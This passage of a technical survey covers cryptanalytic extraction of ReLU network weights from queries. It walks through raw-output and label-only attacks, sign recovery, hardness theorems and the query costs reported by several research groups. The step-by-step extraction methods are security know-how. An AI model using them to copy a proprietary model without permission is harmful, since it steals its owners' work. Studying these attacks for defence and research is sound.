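An attacker working on the second layer measures the same signature, (4, −3), at every critical point of this neuron where P and Q are both active, and so adds a nonexistent neuron to the second layer. The same error happens across several layers if the neurons in between keep the same on-off pattern, because those layers then act as one fixed matrix.

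Where only P is active, the deeper neuron has the same signature as P, so its critical point falls into P's group. Liu and colleagues found two such neurons.

They filter out the deeper neurons in stages:

1. For each critical point, they use its estimated signature to calculate 100 places where its boundary should cross boundaries they already know, and query the network there. If the kink is missing at any of these places, the boundary has bent at a neuron they have not recovered, so they mark the point as deeper.
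2. They merge the remaining points by intersecting their solution sets, and discard any group smaller than a tenth of the largest.
3. For each group that is left, they count how many of the points marked as deeper also match it, and divide by the group's size. They discard the group if this ratio exceeds 0.1 in 8-wide networks or 0.2 in 16-wide ones. If the ratio is above zero and at least half the weights are missing, they discard the group as well.

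None of these tests is conclusive alone. A deeper boundary may not bend at any of the 100 places, and the thresholds come from experiments on a few networks. In the fourth layer of the 8-wide MNIST network, though, applying the tests together to 3,000 critical points left only genuine groups, and the one neuron without a group was always inactive.

False groups are rarer in wide networks because two critical points seldom share the same on-off pattern across hundreds of neurons. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points from a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons. For the fourth layer, they got 189 groups of more than two points, only three of which came from other layers.

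The difficulty in such networks is the computing time, because the number of comparisons grows at least with the square of the number of points. Liu and colleagues suggest first discarding signatures whose entries vary unusually widely, which they expect of deeper neurons. Their formula supports this only under a condition. If the weights average zero and have variance σ², and half of the d neurons in each layer are active, a neuron L layers too deep produces apparent weights with variance

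σ²·(dσ²/2)ᴸ.

This grows with L only if dσ² is greater than 2, and a common way of initialising ReLU networks sets dσ² to exactly 2. In the 256-wide network, the filter still raised the fourth layer's share of the critical points from about 12% to as much as 26%. Liu and colleagues calculate that this would make merging about five times faster, but hardware limits kept them from measuring the speed-up.

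### Eight layers from start to finish

When working from queries alone, rounding errors also have to stay small enough to solve the next layer, so Liu and colleagues added the rescaling and refinement steps described earlier. In the second layer of the 8-wide MNIST network, the largest of the neurons' arbitrary scales was 289 times the smallest. Without rescaling, one third-layer neuron's ratio of second weight to first came out as 0.95 instead of 0.92.

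On a desktop processor, the complete run took 1 hour 47 minutes for the MNIST network and about 19.5 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The runs used roughly 300 million and 930 million queries, respectively, or about 40,000 per weight. Carlini and colleagues needed at most about 310 queries per weight for their shallower networks.

The CIFAR-10 copy had a relative error of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on about 73% of inputs, and the MNIST copy had a relative error of at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on 75%. The inputs came from a box extending 1,000 units from the origin along each axis, which Liu and colleagues chose so that most neurons would switch on or off somewhere inside it. Ordinary pixel values fill only a tiny part of this box, so the copies could do better or worse on real images.

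Liu and colleagues also report that they recovered 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's effective weights, meaning those that can affect the output somewhere in the box. But about 98% of all the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. They recovered 90% to 95% of the effective weights in each of the third through eighth hidden layers, and 85% to 93% in each of the last four hidden layers of the MNIST network.

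The attack did not fully recover an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. It stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those with low precision. Without the other four, it could not determine the signs or continue to the eighth layer. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, the same method recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each of layers 4 to 8. So the repairs work at this depth, and accumulated error more likely caused the failure. Liu and colleagues name floating-point error as the main limit on complete runs. In the abstract of the version they posted in February 2026, they say the attack consistently extracts at least eight layers, but for the 16-wide network this is true only with the earlier layers supplied.

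Slightly shallower networks of this width can be recovered even when each query returns much less information. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes fully recovering networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons from class labels, except for neurons that are never or almost never active.

### The weights that stay missing

Many of the missing weights make no difference because the two neurons each one connects are never active together in the box. In a test on the 8-wide MNIST network with the earlier layers supplied, 104 of the 123 missing weights were of this kind.

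The 19 effective weights that were missing fall into two groups. Eleven were simply expensive to find, because the attack had not come across a critical point that reveals them. The other eight were what Liu and colleagues call unreachable. A network with one input shows how this happens. Let two first-layer neurons output J = ReLU(x) and K = ReLU(x − 2), and let a second-layer neuron have the pre-activation

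z = J + wK − 1.

At x = 1, z is zero and K is inactive, so a measurement there contains no information about w. For x > 2, z equals x − 1 + w(x − 2), which stays positive if w is at least −1. The neuron then has no other critical point, so the attack never measures w, although the output depends on w for every x > 2. The weight might still be recoverable another way, such as from the size of K's kink at x = 2, but the attack doesn't currently use that information.

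Collecting more critical points helps only with the weights that are reachable but take many queries to recover. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of points from 3,000 to 6,000, again with the earlier layers supplied, the number of these weights still missing fell from 11 to 5 in the 8-wide MNIST network and from 25 to 7 in the 16-wide one. The eight unreachable weights stayed missing.

To measure how much the missing weights matter, Liu and colleagues use coverage, the share of inputs at which the network uses none of them. Doubling the number of critical points raised coverage from 71% to 80% in the 16-wide network, which had no unreachable weights, but only from 74.1% to 74.8% in the 8-wide network.

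A single unrecovered weight can cause most of the error in a recovered network. In the complete CIFAR-10 run, one missing weight in the fourth layer was in use on 23% of inputs. It involved a neuron that is active 98% of the time, and Liu and colleagues expect more queries to recover the weight. In the MNIST run, an unreachable weight in the seventh layer was in use on 11% of inputs.

### Sorting the kinks before measuring them

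All these attacks calculate a signature for every critical point before working out which layer it came from, so they use many queries on points they later discard. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, sort the points before calculating signatures. They search along three parallel lines in the same plane. A first-layer boundary is flat, so it crosses the plane in a straight line and its three kinks line up. The kinks of a deeper neuron generally don't line up, provided its boundary bends between the lines.

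The attacker then needs a signature for only about one critical point per first-layer neuron. Computing the signatures therefore takes on the order of d₁·d₀ queries instead of N·log N·d₀, where N is the number of neurons in the whole network, d₀ is the number of inputs and d₁ is the width of the first hidden layer.

The same idea works for the second layer if the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons. The attacker searches in a region where every first-layer neuron is active. None of them switches there, so the second-layer boundaries are flat too.

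On a 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, Duan and Tang recovered the first layer's signatures in 1.7% of the time existing methods needed, with 3.2% of the queries. For the second layer, the figures were 3.7% and 0.1%. However, these two layers were already the easiest. In the complete MNIST run by Liu and colleagues, signatures for the first two layers took 19 minutes out of 1 hour 47, so eliminating that time would shorten the attack by less than a fifth.

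### Using all the outputs

Abad and colleagues work on the rounding errors instead, by combining the measurements from all the outputs. Put the slopes of every output with respect to every input into a matrix, and write J₁ and J₂ for this matrix on the two sides of a kink. If only one neuron has switched, then

J₁ − J₂ = c·rᵀ,

where r is the direction in input space that the neuron responds to, and c lists the neuron's effects on the outputs. Every row of the difference is a multiple of r. If several neurons have switched, the rows no longer share one direction, which warns the attacker that the point is unusable.

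Abad and colleagues compared this method with a single-output method modelled on that of Carlini and colleagues, using networks with one hidden layer. In 64-bit arithmetic, both found the directions almost exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, on networks trained on MNIST, the median worst error in a neuron's weights and bias was 4.1 × 10⁻³ for the single-output method and 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ for this one, which used 1,570 queries per neuron instead of about 6,200. In 16-bit arithmetic, only 1% to 2% of the attempted measurements were usable, and on trained networks both methods had errors of about 0.22, too large to be of much use.

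Measuring slopes over longer steps, which should reduce rounding error, further lowered the worst error in 64-bit arithmetic from about 10⁻¹⁰ to a few times 10⁻¹⁵ and took about 55,000 queries per neuron. In 32-bit arithmetic, longer steps increased the error. The attacker has to check that a longer step stays within one linear region, and rounding made this check so unreliable that about half the accepted steps crossed a boundary.

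Combining outputs might let a complete attack recover deeper networks, but Abad and colleagues have not tried it on a network with more than one hidden layer. Combining outputs also would not have helped with the 16-wide network on which Liu and colleagues' attack failed, because that network has only one output.

The table compares the main results in the raw-output setting. The attackers knew the architecture in every case, and the third column lists anything else they had. Query totals cover the recovery of both signatures and signs except where noted in the last column, and a dash means there is no comparable total.

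| Network | Attack | Also known | Queries | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | nothing | 3 million | under 1 hour | worst-case error 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | nothing | 230,000 | – | worst-case error 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | Liu and colleagues | nothing | 300 million | 1 h 47 min | relative error up to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |
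| 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | Liu and colleagues | nothing | 930 million | 19 h 31 min | relative error up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on about 73% of inputs |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | Liu and colleagues | nothing | 590 million | over 8 h | stopped at layer 7 |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | Liu and colleagues | all layers before the one attacked | 370 million | 11 h 17 min | 99.8% of effective weights, signatures only |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | Foerster and colleagues | all layers before the one attacked | – | stopped after 36 h on layer 4 | 6 of 16 neurons in layer 4 |
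| 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 | Canales-Martínez and colleagues | all signatures | – | 32 min, projected for 256 cores | 10 of 2,048 signs wrong, signs only |

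## Which weights can be recovered at all, and at what proven cost?

Many of the weights missing from the eight-layer copies by Liu and colleagues have no effect on the output anywhere in the tested box, so no query inside the box could have revealed them. Some networks also allow weight changes other than permutation and positive rescaling that leave the function the same, and these limit what any attack can recover.

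### Weights that the function leaves open

The simplest case is a neuron that is never active. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two first-layer neurons. These outputs are never negative, so the pre-activation is at most −1 and the neuron always outputs zero. Replacing the −2 with −3 leaves the network's output the same, and so does any change to the neuron's outgoing weights.

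Two neurons can also share a boundary:

2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 1) = 5·ReLU(x − 1).

If two neurons in the original network share a kink at x = 1, an attacker may find one kink and record one neuron with outgoing weight 5. The copy computes the right function, but the attacker can't tell from the function how the original divided the 5 between the two neurons. If the weights are random, the probability that two kinks coincide exactly is zero.

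A single weight can be undetermined when the two neurons it connects are never active together. Suppose the first layer outputs J = ReLU(x) and K = ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation K + wJ − 1. For negative x, J is zero, so w has no effect. For positive x, K is zero and the pre-activation is wx − 1, so the neuron is inactive if w ≤ 0. All w ≤ 0 therefore give the same function, and an attacker can learn only that w is not positive.

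Later layers can also hide a first-layer kink completely. In ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4), the inner neuron switches at x = 0, but the outer one stays inactive until x = 2, so the graph has no kink at 0. Moving the inner boundary to x = 1 and changing the outer bias to −2 gives the same function, ReLU(2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2). Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe this as hiding a hyperplane. A first-layer boundary is hidden in this way only if every second-layer neuron hides it.

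### How common these networks are

Almost every network with one hidden layer has only the permutation and rescaling symmetries. For deeper networks, *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that at least one such network exists in every architecture with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and no hidden layer wider than the layer before it. Any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function as this network on a bounded open set of inputs must have the same weights up to permutation and rescaling, unless it belongs to a negligible set of degenerate networks.

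The proof uses the fact that a boundary can bend only where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. A neuron in the last hidden layer may have a flat boundary, as first-layer neurons do, but no other boundary bends at it. If a boundary starts a chain of m further boundaries, each bending at the one before, its neuron must be at least m layers before the last hidden layer. Phuong and Lampert construct a network in which every first-layer boundary starts a chain that reaches the last hidden layer, so the kinks alone identify the first layer. They then remove that layer and repeat the argument.

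This result covers only some architectures, although Rolnick and Körding describe it as covering all of them. Phuong and Lampert conjectured that it fails outside their class. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proved a similar result for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In these architectures, randomly chosen weights have a positive probability of being determined by the network's function up to permutation and rescaling. The question was still open for some mixed shapes, such as 10-20-5-5-1, where one hidden layer is wider than the input and a later one is narrower.

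Networks with extra symmetries also have positive probability. The never-active neuron above shows why, since small changes to its weights leave it inactive. For two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Apart from degenerate cases, the function fails to determine the weights if and only if at least one of these holds:

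- A second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- A second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always active, so part of its bias can move to the output layer.
- One first-layer neuron has positive weights to every second-layer neuron, while all the other second-layer weights and biases are negative. The second layer then hides that neuron's boundary.

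These patterns become rare as the layers get wider. For the 10-10-10-1 architecture used in the early experiments, Gegenfurtner and colleagues' bounds imply that the function determines the weights for between 99.0% and 99.5% of all weight settings.

Greater depth makes such networks less common. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick tested this using the functional dimension, a quantity that Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) had defined in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU neural networks*. It counts the independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. If it is as large as rescaling allows, the network has no further continuous symmetry. They estimated it by computing the output's gradient with respect to the weights at many inputs and taking the rank of the resulting matrix. For each architecture, they tested 5,000 random weight settings. The table shows the share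 with full functional dimension when the input and all hidden layers have the same width:

| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Sampling can only underestimate the functional dimension, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also untrained and had biases close to zero. With the input dimension fixed at five, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share.

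The cause of the missing dimensions is unclear. Their number tended to be a multiple of the layer width, but a neuron that is never active removes twice the width, and a pair of neurons that are never active together removes only one dimension. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick suspect that later layers erase detail from earlier ones, or that the values entering a layer do not vary in every direction.

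Testing two consecutive layers at a time can miss extra symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers determines its own weights, but the three layers together do not.

An attacker who only wants a working copy can give an undetermined weight any value that preserves the function. But any theorem that guarantees recovery of the original weights has to exclude networks with such weights.

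### Given examples and chosen queries

Fitting a network to a given list of inputs and outputs is a harder problem than recovering a network's weights with queries. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether some network with two layers and three neurons fits such a list is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

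Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that this result concerns examples chosen by an adversary. Those examples may give little information about where any neuron switches, and perhaps no network fits them. An attacker with query access knows that a network fits the answers, and can search for a kink and measure the weights there. The proof therefore doesn't apply to such an attacker, although this alone doesn't show that the attacker's task is easy.

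Random examples can be hard to learn from too. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all networks with two hidden layers from normally distributed inputs and exact outputs, provided that Learning with Rounding, a problem used in cryptography, is hard enough. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) had already shown the same for three hidden layers, under a different assumption. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) shows that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn when the inputs come from a finite grid, assuming that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. With slightly noisy outputs, even one hidden layer is hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions, according to *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden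 Layer Neural Networks* (2024). None of these four results applies to an attacker who chooses the inputs.

### What the query algorithms guarantee

With queries, one hidden layer is provably learnable. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, cover every such network, including those with nearly identical neurons or more neurons than inputs. Let F have d inputs and k neurons, with weight vectors of length at most R and biases of size at most B. (Rescaling makes every outgoing weight 1 or −1.) With high probability, their algorithm returns a network F′ with one hidden layer such that

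E[(F(x) − F′(x))²] ≤ ε

for normally distributed x. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B and 1/ε.

The recovered network F′ need not have the same neurons as the target network F. Two neurons can be so similar that no fixed number of queries would separate them, so the algorithm recovers only representatives of each cluster of similar neurons. It divides a random line into equal intervals, measures the network's affine function at each midpoint, and treats the differences between these functions as candidate neurons. Linear regression then finds their outgoing weights.

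The algorithm's polynomial dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. Missing a bump like the earlier one, with width s and height s/2, adds on the order of s³ to the squared error. To keep the error below ε, an attacker must therefore find bumps of width about ε^(1/3), which takes on the order of ε^(−1/3) queries.

Daniely and Granot reproduce the function exactly, but they exclude cases like the bump. They call a network δ-regular if it is at least a margin δ away from various coincidences. Among other things, the kinks along each input axis must be at least δ apart and within 1/δ of the origin, no two linear pieces along an axis may have the same affine function, and no two boundaries may be nearly parallel. For one hidden layer of d₁ neurons, the algorithm needs on the order of

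d₁·log(1/δ) + d₁·d

queries. The second term is the number of first-layer weights. The attacker does not need to know the width in advance.

For two hidden layers, Daniely and Granot add two conditions. The first hidden layer must be no wider than the input, and for any non-negative first-layer outputs, a small increase or decrease in any one of them must change the network's output. The number of queries and the running time are then polynomial in d, both layer widths and log(1/δ). They prove that the second condition holds for most random weights if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Many networks in the experiments get narrower instead. An 80-40-20-1 network would need 140 neurons in its second hidden layer, instead of 20, for this result to apply. Daniely and Granot left deeper networks to future work.

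The running time of Daniely and Granot's algorithm depends on log(1/δ), so δ can be extremely small. They show that adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to each weight almost certainly makes a network regular enough for a polynomial running time. For the bump, this makes the slopes on its two sides differ very slightly, which an attacker with exact outputs can detect and use to search by halving. But with d = 784 inputs, the added numbers are no larger than 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. A 64-bit floating-point number has only about 16 significant digits, so on a real computer they would usually disappear in rounding. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that limited output precision may prevent practical use, especially when δ is very small.

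### Networks that stay hard to copy with queries

Copying some networks exactly takes many queries, even with unlimited computing power. Jagielski and colleagues build such a network from tent functions, each made of three ReLUs. Each tent is zero outside a short interval and is scaled to peak at 1 in the middle. They add k tents, one for each of k inputs, subtract k − 1 and apply another ReLU. The result is positive only if all k inputs are close to the middle of their intervals.

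If each input can take p values, this positive spot could be in any of p^k places. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the attacker needs about p^k queries. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, queries for a network with only 30 first-layer neurons. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it applies only to exact copies, since a copy that always returns zero would be wrong on only about one input in 10²⁴.

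Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved that some networks are hard to copy even approximately. Their proof uses pseudorandom functions, which depend on a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a function from a random one, even by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers can compute such functions on bit strings. An attacker who could copy these networks could predict their outputs, and so distinguish the functions from random ones.

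The attacker can also submit inputs between the bit strings, where a kink might reveal the key. To prevent this, the network first rounds each input to bits, using a steep but continuous function. Wherever the rounding is incomplete, the network subtracts a large penalty, and a final ReLU sets the result to zero. The neurons that contain the key switch only in these regions, so their critical points produce no kinks in the output. An attacker could calculate the answer to any real-valued query from a single bit-string query, so the extra inputs don't help.

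The theorem relies on one of two standard cryptographic assumptions, decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors. (Learning with Errors is the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors.) If either assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every polynomial-size ReLU network of a certain constant depth to within a small constant squared error, even if it can query the network at any real-valued input.

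Similar hardness results for functions on bit strings are older. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how Angluin and Kharitonov showed that learning can be hard even with queries, if some public-key encryption stays secure when an attacker can request decryptions.

The theorem doesn't establish the minimum number of hidden layers that makes a network hard to recover. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues connect that question to finding the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which they call a longstanding open question. The theorem is consistent with Daniely and Granot's algorithm for two hidden layers, because that algorithm requires every small change to a first-layer output to affect the result, and zeroed-out areas violate this requirement.

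Under the stated assumptions, the theorems imply that no polynomial-time attack works on every ReLU network. They do not show that a network trained on images is hard to copy, because all these hard networks are artificial, with the secret written directly into the weights.

### "Polynomial time" in the experimental papers

Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe their attack as running in polynomial time and as applicable, in principle, to arbitrarily deep and wide networks. Unlike the theorems above, this is a count of operations under favourable conditions. They assume that:

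- all arithmetic on real numbers is exact, and each operation takes one unit of time;
- the attacker can change inputs by arbitrarily small amounts and read outputs to arbitrary precision;
- the search finds a critical point for every neuron that matters;
- none of the systems of linear equations is singular.

They expect the last two conditions to fail only in unlucky cases. They compare the attack to most attacks on ciphers, which are also heuristics. A network that hides a pseudorandom function would break the condition on critical points by design.

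The assumption of exact arithmetic matters more in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect the number of bits required to grow only polynomially with network size, because the attack uses polynomially many operations. They do not prove this, and deeper networks may need more than 64-bit precision. In the complete runs by Liu and colleagues, floating-point error was already the main limit at eight hidden layers. The polynomial operation count improves on trying all 2ⁿ sign combinations in a layer of n neurons, but it does not predict how deep an attack can go on a given machine.

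### Checking whether a copy is equivalent

Even with both sets of weights, it can be hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers v₁, …, v_d add up to a target T. Let each input be 0 or 1, so that s = v·x is the sum of the selected numbers. For whole numbers, define

f(x) = ReLU(s − T + ½) + ReLU(s − T − ½) − 2·ReLU(s − T).

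This equals ½ when s = T and 0 for every other whole number s. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 with target 12, f is ½ at x = (1, 0, 1), because 3 + 9 = 12. With target 13, no selection adds up to the target, so f is zero on all eight inputs. Deciding whether f is equivalent to a network that always returns zero therefore solves the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

The proof depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If the inputs can be any real numbers, s can always reach T (unless all the v's are zero), and the difference is easy to find. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test over all real inputs for networks with two hidden layers, provided the first is no wider than the input and the weights are not degenerate. They cite complexity results suggesting that efficient tests can't go much further.

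Experimenters therefore measure agreement on samples. Jagielski and colleagues report the share of test images on which the original and the copy predict the same class. They also report the gap between the two networks' raw scores, which is usually a stricter test. In another test, they altered images slightly so that the copy misclassified them. For their one-hidden-layer networks, the original misclassified all of these images too.

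Random samples can support the (ε, δ) definition of equivalence but cannot establish exact equality. If none of N random inputs has an error above ε, we can be 95% confident that such errors affect at most about 3/N of all inputs. Supporting δ = 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion samples, and those samples would still miss a spot as small as the one in the tent construction.

An experimenter who has the original weights can also compare them with the recovered ones. If the two sets are close enough, the outputs must be close on any bounded set of inputs. The reverse doesn't hold, because an undetermined weight can differ greatly without affecting the output. Phuong and Lampert also suggest that far more weight settings may approximate a function closely than reproduce it exactly. A large weight error therefore doesn't prove that the copy is bad, which is why Liu and colleagues counted only the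 weights that can affect the output.

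## Can weights be recovered from class labels alone?

Class labels alone are enough to recover small networks, but the attacker has to look for a different kind of bend. A label has no slope, so queries cannot detect a typical critical point and can reveal only a change of class.

The inputs where the class changes form the decision boundary, on which the two highest scores are equal. Within one linear region both scores are affine, so their difference is affine and the decision boundary is flat. Where the decision boundary crosses a neuron boundary, the formula for the difference changes and the decision boundary bends. In their 2024 attack on the hard-label setting, Carlini and colleagues call an input on both boundaries a dual point. Dual points are a tiny fraction of all critical points, but the attacker can find them from labels.

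### A decision boundary with four bends

Take a network with two inputs and two classes, and let g be the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat":

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) − 1.

The first neuron is A from the earlier examples. Call the other two C and D. The label is "dog" where g is positive and "cat" where it is negative, and the decision boundary has five straight pieces:

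| Piece | Active neurons | Equation | Direction of its normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| from far below up to (2, 0) | C | x₁ = 2 | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) to (1, 1) | A, C | x₁ + x₂ = 2 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) to (−1, 2) | A | x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 | (1, 2) |
| (−1, 2) to (−2, 2) | A, D | x₂ = 2 | (0, 1) |
| from (−2, 2) down | D | x₁ = −2 | (1, 0) |

The attacker, who sees only labels, finds the first bend as follows:

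1. They pick two inputs with different labels, say (0, −1), a cat, and (3, −1), a dog. Halving the segment between them twenty times locates the boundary point (2, −1) to within 0.000003.
2. They find a second boundary point close by, such as (2, −0.9), and walk in the direction from the first point to the second.
3. They continue until the straight path leaves the decision boundary. The point (2, −0.1) is still on it, but (2, 0.5) lies well inside dog territory. Halving between these two gives the bend, (2, 0).
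4. They search for the decision boundary again beyond the bend, find (1.5, 0.5), and measure the normal on each side.

To measure a normal n, the attacker steps off the boundary by α along the first axis, then searches along axis j for the signed distance β that leads back to it. Since αn₁ + βnⱼ = 0, the ratio nⱼ/n₁ is −α/β. For example, a step of 0.1 along x₁ from (1.5, 0.5) leads to (1.6, 0.5), and the boundary is 0.1 below that point. Here α = 0.1 and β = −0.1, so the ratio is 1 and the normal points along (1, 1). On the vertical piece, a step along x₂ stays on the boundary, so the second entry of the normal is zero.

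With full outputs, the attacker would measure the gradients of g on the two sides of the bend, (1, 0) and (2, 2), and subtract the first from the second to get A's weights, (1, 2). Labels give only the directions of these gradients, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and not their lengths. The difference between unknown multiples of these directions could point in many directions, so one bend does not determine A's weights.

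A second bend caused by the same neuron supplies the missing information. A also causes the bend at (−2, 2), and the line through (2, 0) and (−2, 2) is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 = 0, which gives A's signature and bias. But any two points lie on some line, so an attacker who wrongly paired (−2, 2) with C's bend at (1, 1) would record a neuron x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 that doesn't exist. In two dimensions, only a third bend on the same line can confirm a match. C and D each cause a single bend here, so this method can't recover them.

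### More inputs make matching easier

With more inputs, the normals themselves show which bends belong together. A neuron's weight vector is always a combination of the two normals at its bend, so it lies in the plane that they span. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 2, 1). At one of its bends the normals point along (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1), and at another along (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 1). Then

(2, 2, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (1, 3, 1) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 1),

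and only multiples of (1, 2, 1) lie in both planes.

With three inputs, any two such planes share a line, so a shared line doesn't show that two bends come from the same neuron. With four or more inputs, planes from unrelated neurons normally meet only at the origin, so a shared line is good evidence that the two bends come from one neuron. Biswas and colleagues add that the normals at different bends must vary enough, because two bends on the same flat piece share a normal and can match by accident.

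Carlini and colleagues describe the same calculation using the directions that run along the bend. With d inputs, each bend has d − 2 independent directions, all lying in the neuron's boundary. Two bends together normally give the d − 1 independent directions needed to determine the boundary's orientation.

For deeper layers, the attacker uses the matrix Γ to carry these directions through the layers already recovered, then treats the target layer as if it were the first. Inactive neurons in the previous layer leave gaps, as in the raw-output attack. To fill them, the attacker needs a number of dual points per neuron that grows at least logarithmically with the layer's width.

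### Signs from distances

The wiggle test for signs relies on the size of output changes, which can't be measured from labels alone, so Carlini and colleagues compare distances instead. Starting at a dual point, they walk along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer bends it again. They count the shorter walk as a vote that its side is the active one.

The estimate used for the wiggle implies that a step changes the target neuron about as much as all the others in its layer combined, so the layer's output changes about √2 times as much on the active side as on the inactive side. Later neurons therefore tend to change faster on the active side, and one of them tends to reach zero sooner there. Bends caused by the target's own layer or an earlier one can't be used to determine the sign. The attacker already knows the signatures in those layers, so it can recognise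 these bends and either follow the boundary past them or discard the dual point.

In the network that Carlini and colleagues tested, the ratio of the two speeds was about 1.2 instead of √2. In the third hidden layer, later neurons moved faster on the active side at 82% of dual points on average, and at 59% for the hardest neuron. If votes are independent, reaching 99% confidence about a neuron takes about 1,000 votes when each is right 55% of the time, and about 100 when each is right 65% of the time. Biswas and colleagues caution that a consistent fault in the program could make the votes unanimous but wrong.

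The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so the attacker instead measures the distance to the point where a different decision boundary cuts across. This requires at least three classes.

### From four neurons to 832

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), by Yi Chen and colleagues, describes the first attack that can in theory recover a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels. According to Carlini and colleagues, the attack handles only two-class networks and tries every combination of signs, and the largest network it recovered had four neurons in two hidden layers. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' abstract, which mentions an attack on a network of 10⁵ parameters that took several hours on one processor core. A four-neuron network would need about 25,000 inputs to have that many parameters.

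Carlini and colleagues then tested their method on a 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights and biases. It classifies 52% of test images correctly. They recovered the signatures, usually to 18 bits or more, in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors. Recovering the signs took an estimated 8.5 hours on the same machine. All 832 signs were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second run because their votes were too close.

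The abstract calls this extraction in the hard-label setting, but labels were far from the only thing the program used:

- It attacked each layer with the true earlier layers in place, so errors could not accumulate.
- It computed the normals from the network's own gradients instead of searching for them with labels.
- The 16 hours leave out the time to work out which dual points belong to the same neuron. Carlini and colleagues estimate that comparing a million points pair by pair would take weeks.
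- The sign test started from dual points and normals that the program already had.

They describe the saving from gradients as a constant factor, but the factor is large. With 3,072 inputs, finding one normal without gradients takes 3,071 searches of 50 halvings each, or about 150,000 queries. Every dual point needs two normals. The deeper layers required up to millions of dual points because some neurons in the previous layer were almost never active. A million dual points would take about 3 × 10¹¹ queries, some 300 times as many as the longest raw-output run by Liu and colleagues.

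Biswas and colleagues, who built on the published code, found other places where it uses more than class labels. It uses the gap between the scores to detect the decision boundary, hidden activations to group dual points, and the true weights to scale and check candidate signatures. When they switched off only the use of the score gap on a network with 256 hidden neurons, the number of accepted weight directions fell from 142 to 24. A better search might recover the missing directions. Still, the CIFAR-10 result is best read as a test of each step under favourable conditions. Carlini and colleagues leave a complete attack from labels to future work.

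### Is the cost really polynomial?

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron in polynomially many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption fails as networks get deeper.

Ito and colleagues call a neuron persistent if it is active on almost every input and dead if it is almost always inactive. Both kinds are equally hard to find because they rarely switch, so their boundaries rarely meet the decision boundary, where the attacker is searching. Missing a persistent neuron does more harm than missing a dead one because it contributes to later layers on almost every input.

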